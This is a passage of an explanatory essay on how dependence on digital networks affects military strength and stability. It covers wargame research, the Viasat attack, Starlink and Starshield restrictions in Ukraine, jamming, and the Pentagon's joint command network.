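| Dependent | 90% | 30% | 60% |

With these figures, the dependent state does better than the enabled one only if an early attack has less than a one in three chance of success. A network can therefore make the same military harder or easier to defeat, depending on how likely the enemy is to disable the network and how well the force fights without it.

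Schneider assumed in 2016 that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, which would make it impossible for a force to be highly capable and have few vulnerabilities. Other scholars have since questioned that assumption. *Surfing the Chaos* (Bryant 2018) raises a different objection. Bryant, an Air Force colonel who worked on the service's information security, points out that America's likely opponents also depend on networks, some of which are more modern than America's. If both sides lose their networks, the side that is better at fighting without instructions has the advantage. An enemy that isn't sure it would have that advantage has less to gain from attacking first.

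### Who strikes first in a wargame?

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested part of the paradox with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably cut the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group had both the weapon and the weakness, and a fourth had neither.

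None of the teams with only the weakness used nuclear weapons, even in the second, more violent scenario, in which the neighbour invaded. Many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear use. If fear of losing a network makes states strike first, these teams should have been the most aggressive.

The teams with the cyber weapon behaved more dangerously. In the second scenario, 82% of those with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of those with both. In the first group, 21% used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the second group and no other teams. Over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans.

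The game therefore supports the paradox's claim that an exposed network is a tempting target, but not its claim that the network's owner will panic and shoot first. The evidence on nuclear use is thin, since 21% of a group this size is only about six teams. The teams also faced no live opponent, and the game covered nuclear networks, not the conventional ones that Schneider wrote about in 2016. Some teams with exposed networks coped in another risky way, by giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch or by handing the decision to a machine, much as Soviet leaders had partly done with Perimeter.

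### When a conventional attack looks like a nuclear one

Some command posts and satellites, including the AEHF satellites, serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, warned in 2018 that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack these shared systems to win the conventional battle. Each side's nuclear network could then break down without anyone intending it.

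These odds are invented to illustrate the effect of using the same satellites for nuclear orders and conventional traffic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an enemy in a conventional war is secretly preparing a nuclear strike, and that this enemy would attack the satellites carrying nuclear orders 90% of the time. An enemy with no nuclear plans would attack them 50% of the time if they also carried conventional traffic, but only 2% of the time if they didn't.

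| Satellites | Chance of an attack on them during the war | Chance that an attack means a nuclear strike is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 50% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear only | 2.9% | 31% |

An attack on shared satellites is weak evidence of a coming nuclear strike. A calm leader who knew these figures could therefore wait, but no leader would know them. With shared satellites, leaders would also face an attack on their nuclear communications in half of such wars instead of one in 35, and each attack would damage their ability to retaliate, whatever the enemy intended.

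Separate satellites have a drawback too. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that they let an attacker who wants to disable the nuclear forces be more certain of hitting the right network. In Schneider's scheme, a few large hubs are the worst design in either case, with the highest risk that a conventional war turns nuclear by mistake if they are shared, and the highest risk of a deliberate first strike if they are separate. Many small, separate nodes are the safest design but also the most expensive and least efficient. The US Space Force plans to replace the AEHF satellites with separate groups for nuclear orders and conventional forces.

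AI makes the hubs more important. Warning data used to come from a few satellites. It now comes from many sensors, and software can work around the loss of some of them. But the data flows to a few processing centres that handle conventional and nuclear information together. Schneider worries more about an attacker feeding such a centre false data than about one shutting it down, which would be very difficult. Operators who don't understand how the software reached its answer might then stop trusting anything it produces, just when they most need to know whether an attack is real.

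### Ukraine: an opening strike on a network

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with the kind of attack Schneider had predicted. About an hour before the ground assault, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used KA-SAT, a satellite belonging to the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces were among the customers. The attack also cut off a German company's remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

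The hackers attacked the modems, not the satellite. Maggie Smith and Jason Atwell, writing for the Modern War Institute soon afterwards, thought the hackers had probably sent out a corrupted update. Viasat later reported that the hackers had broken into the system for managing the modems and ordered the modems to overwrite their own memory. In both accounts, the hackers could reach modems scattered across Europe because they all took instructions from one place.

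Smith and Atwell concluded that the attack had wiped out the Ukrainian military's ability to communicate. They cited Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, who had called it "a really huge loss in communications". But in September 2022 Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him, and that the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines, with the satellite link as a backup. If so, Russia chose the target and the moment that the paradox predicts but gained much less from the attack, because Ukraine was digitally enabled but not yet dependent.

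The case is not evidence that the paradox causes wars, because Russia was the stronger side and invaded to control Ukraine, not to get rid of a threatening network.

### Who can switch off Starlink?

The first terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, reached Ukraine four days after the Viasat attack. Ukraine quickly came to rely on them, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). About 47,000 were operating by December 2023 and about 200,000 by autumn 2025. Units use them to watch live video from drones, direct artillery and talk to headquarters. One artilleryman said live video let his unit start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes.

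Starlink has thousands of satellites in low orbit, so shooting down a few would make little difference. Russia has jammed terminals near the front but has never shut the network down. The more serious interruptions have come from SpaceX or from Washington:

- **September 2022.** Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive, according to a Reuters investigation published in 2025. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.
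- **February 2023.** SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the use of Starlink to control attack drones.
- **July 2025.** A fault in SpaceX's own software took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the whole Ukrainian front.
- **Early 2026.** SpaceX limited the speed at which terminals could move and stay connected, because Russian drones were using them. Ukraine's military terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, a version of the service for government customers.
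- **October 2026.** A similar speed limit hit Ukraine's Starshield terminals.

On the morning of 14 October, Ukrainian commanders reported that drones were losing their Starlink connection above 160 km/h. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that one corps said it had cancelled missions. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Slower drones are easier to shoot down, and one commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

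Kuragina reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71% below the previous month's average. The figure covers only one day and comes from a volunteer project that counts strikes from open sources. It may overstate the drop, because a drone that loses its link can't send back video of what it hit. Still, a drop that large is hard to explain by chance.

It remains unclear who ordered the limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield. h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, describes a White House directive to the Pentagon, given while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. A senior US official denied that President Trump had asked for the limits. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield.

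The limits ended on 24 October, but Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced on 12 November that they were back along the entire front. Three days later he said they were making it harder to intercept Russian drones, according to PBS News' *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter* (2026). The limits were still in place in early December, according to *Доступ украинских военных к Starshield остался ограниченным* (2026) from the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

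Schneider's paradox is about what an enemy might do to a network, and here an ally imposed the limits, but the lesson about dependence is the same. The limits were more precise than most attacks, mainly affecting fast-moving drones and leaving much of Ukraine's command system working. In Schneider's terms, Ukraine had become digitally dependent for mid-range drone strikes, which hit targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front, but was still only digitally enabled for much else.

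### Moving the government's data abroad

Ukraine used foreign networks to protect its records as well as its communications. Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required the government to keep its data on servers in the country. Parliament changed the law a week before the invasion, and officials began copying tax, property and education records to data centres abroad. They sent some records over the internet and others on suitcase-sized storage devices that Amazon had flown to Poland. By the end of the year, Amazon had moved more than 10 million gigabytes. Microsoft, which also helped, reported that one of Russia's first cruise missile attacks hit a Ukrainian government data centre.

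Both companies sell cloud services and so have an interest in praising the result, but their reasoning seems sound. A missile that destroys a building in Kyiv can't destroy a copy of its data in Ireland. A copy protects less against someone who can log in to it. In December 2024 hackers broke into the Justice Ministry's registers of property, businesses and births, which took about a month to restore fully. A foreign copy also depends on the cables out of Ukraine and on the host country's goodwill, and Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 show that the host must be out of the enemy's reach.

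### Jammed weapons

Satellite-guided weapons also depend on a network, and a stronger transmitter on the ground can drown out the faint signals they steer by. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine began using it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. That drop raises the number of shells a crew needs for each hit from about 1.4 to nearly 17 on average, and each shell costs around $100,000.

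Ukraine and its suppliers responded to jamming in several ways, all with drawbacks. Crews tried to destroy the jammers first, which takes time and weapons. Engineers fitted some bombs with seekers that home in on a jammer, but these work only while it is transmitting. Both armies now fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Nobody can jam the fibre, but it can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Other drones use onboard software to recognise a target and steer the last stretch themselves, so there may be no operator watching who could call off a mistaken strike.

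Jamming made Ukraine's guided Excalibur shells much less useful within a few weeks, but it didn't disable the whole army, because unguided shells and other weapons still worked. The paradox is mainly about a crippling first blow. In Ukraine, losing a network has more often led to a repeated cycle in which one side finds a weakness and the other works around it, and the side that adapts faster has the advantage.

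### What makes a network survivable?

Engineers and officers recommend broadly the same measures. Each protects against some failures and not others.

| Measure | What it protects against | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Many small satellites | The destruction of a few of them | They may share an owner, software and ground stations |
| Several independent links | The failure or refusal of one supplier | The backups are often slower, and all need equipment and trained staff |
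| Local computing | A cut link to the data centre | Data goes stale, and the computers are smaller and within the enemy's reach |
| Units able to act when cut off | The loss of headquarters | Units may duplicate work, fire on each other or miss an order to stop |
| Practice without the network | Lost skills | It leaves less time to practise with everything working |

Starlink illustrates the limit in the first row. It has thousands of satellites and almost no single point of failure in orbit, yet one software fault stopped all of them in July 2025, and one instruction slowed Ukraine's drones in October 2026. In the beta-factor model, extra satellites reduce independent failures but not shared ones.

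Using links from different suppliers reduces shared failures. If a unit has three independent links and each is down 5% of the time, it loses all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If one company runs all three and has a 1% chance of an outage or a ban, the unit loses them all at least once in 100 attempts, which is at least 80 times as often. Ukraine wants this variety but can't get it quickly. Kuragina finds that it has no full replacement for Starshield and that building its own satellite network would take years, so its most realistic option is to combine other links with drones that need less communication.

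Local computing means keeping the software and data a unit needs on its own vehicles or ships. Without it, a unit has to send its data home for analysis, and if the link breaks, "everything downstream of that stops", as Schuyler Moore, then the technology chief of US Central Command, said in Defense News' *Connectivity will ‘make or break’ US military use of AI, official says*. Quitugua (2025), a former Marine pilot who now works in cybersecurity, argues in *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force* that local computing and preloaded data should be standard equipment. Quitugua adds that many login systems fail without a constant connection, so a unit could be locked out of its own working computer.

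A unit that has lost contact needs to know what its commander wants to achieve so that it can decide for itself how to do it. Armed forces call this approach mission command. Bryant's model is Admiral Nelson, whose captains won the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805 without detailed direction, even after Nelson had been shot. Mission command suits a conventional battle much better than a nuclear one, because a missile crew that attacked on its own initiative would break the "never" half of the always/never requirement.

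Practice is the cheapest item in the table and the easiest to neglect. Modern fighter pilots have ways to work out their position without satellites, but Bryant found that they rarely practised them because satellite navigation is so much easier. Time spent practising the harder methods also leaves less time to train for a war in which all their systems work. Bryant would let commanders decide how to divide the time, as long as pilots meet a minimum standard in both. Quitugua wants the Pentagon to test new systems against jamming and hacking before buying them in quantity, so that designers can't leave crews to deal with those attacks.

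### Should the Pentagon connect everything?

The Pentagon's joint command programme, CJADC2, is the largest current effort to strengthen a military by networking it. Supporters argue that a Navy ship that spots a target should be able to send the target's details straight to whichever Army or Air Force unit can hit it soonest. At present each service has its own networks, and many can't exchange data. Stars and Stripes (2025) gives the example of the Joint Fires Network, a prototype for the Pacific that gives the services and allies a shared picture of targets, along with tools to coordinate strikes.

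An exercise in Estonia in May 2025 gave this argument some support. The Wall Street Journal reported that about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy with drones and their own battlefield network, Delta, "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes in about half a day. But the Ukrainians had three years' experience of drone warfare, and the NATO troops had hardly tried to hide. Nobody can tell how much of the result was due to Delta, and apparently nobody ran the exercise without it for comparison.

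Pentagon officials had compared the programme to Uber, which matches passengers with drivers. Smith and Atwell, two of the programme's sharpest critics, asked what happens when Uber has no signal. They argue that each added device gives an attacker another way in, and that separate systems are safer because an attacker has to break into each one. They also fear that distant generals will use the shared picture of the battlefield to micromanage, and that officers will defer to the software's recommendations.

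Separate systems limit how far an attacker can spread, but a unit whose own system fails may be unable to connect to its neighbour's. Russian troops had this problem in 2022. When their military communications broke down, many switched to mobile phones, which Ukrainians could intercept and locate. A joint network could give such troops another secure route, as long as the routes don't all rely on the same software or encryption keys.

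So far the audits have found that the network hardly exists, which is a more basic problem. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that after six years the services were still pursuing projects "largely in isolation" and without clear goals. This probably has the unintended benefit of limiting the harm one fault could do, but it also means the Pentagon is paying for a joint network it isn't getting.

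The Army's own version, Next Generation Command and Control, has moved faster. In September 2025 an internal Army memo rated an early prototype "very high risk" because the Army couldn't control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems. In 2026 GAO told the Army to produce a detailed schedule for fielding the system and an estimate of its total cost. The Pentagon agreed, while the Army asked Congress for nearly $4 billion to develop it further, DefenseScoop reported.

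The memo dealt with security and the auditors with management, but neither measured how well a brigade would fight if the system failed halfway through a battle. The Army could find out by running the same exercise three times, once with the network working, once with it failing partway through, and once with a brigade that had trained on older equipment. If the brigade that lost its network did worse than the one that never had it, the Army would have built the digitally dependent force that Schneider warned about.
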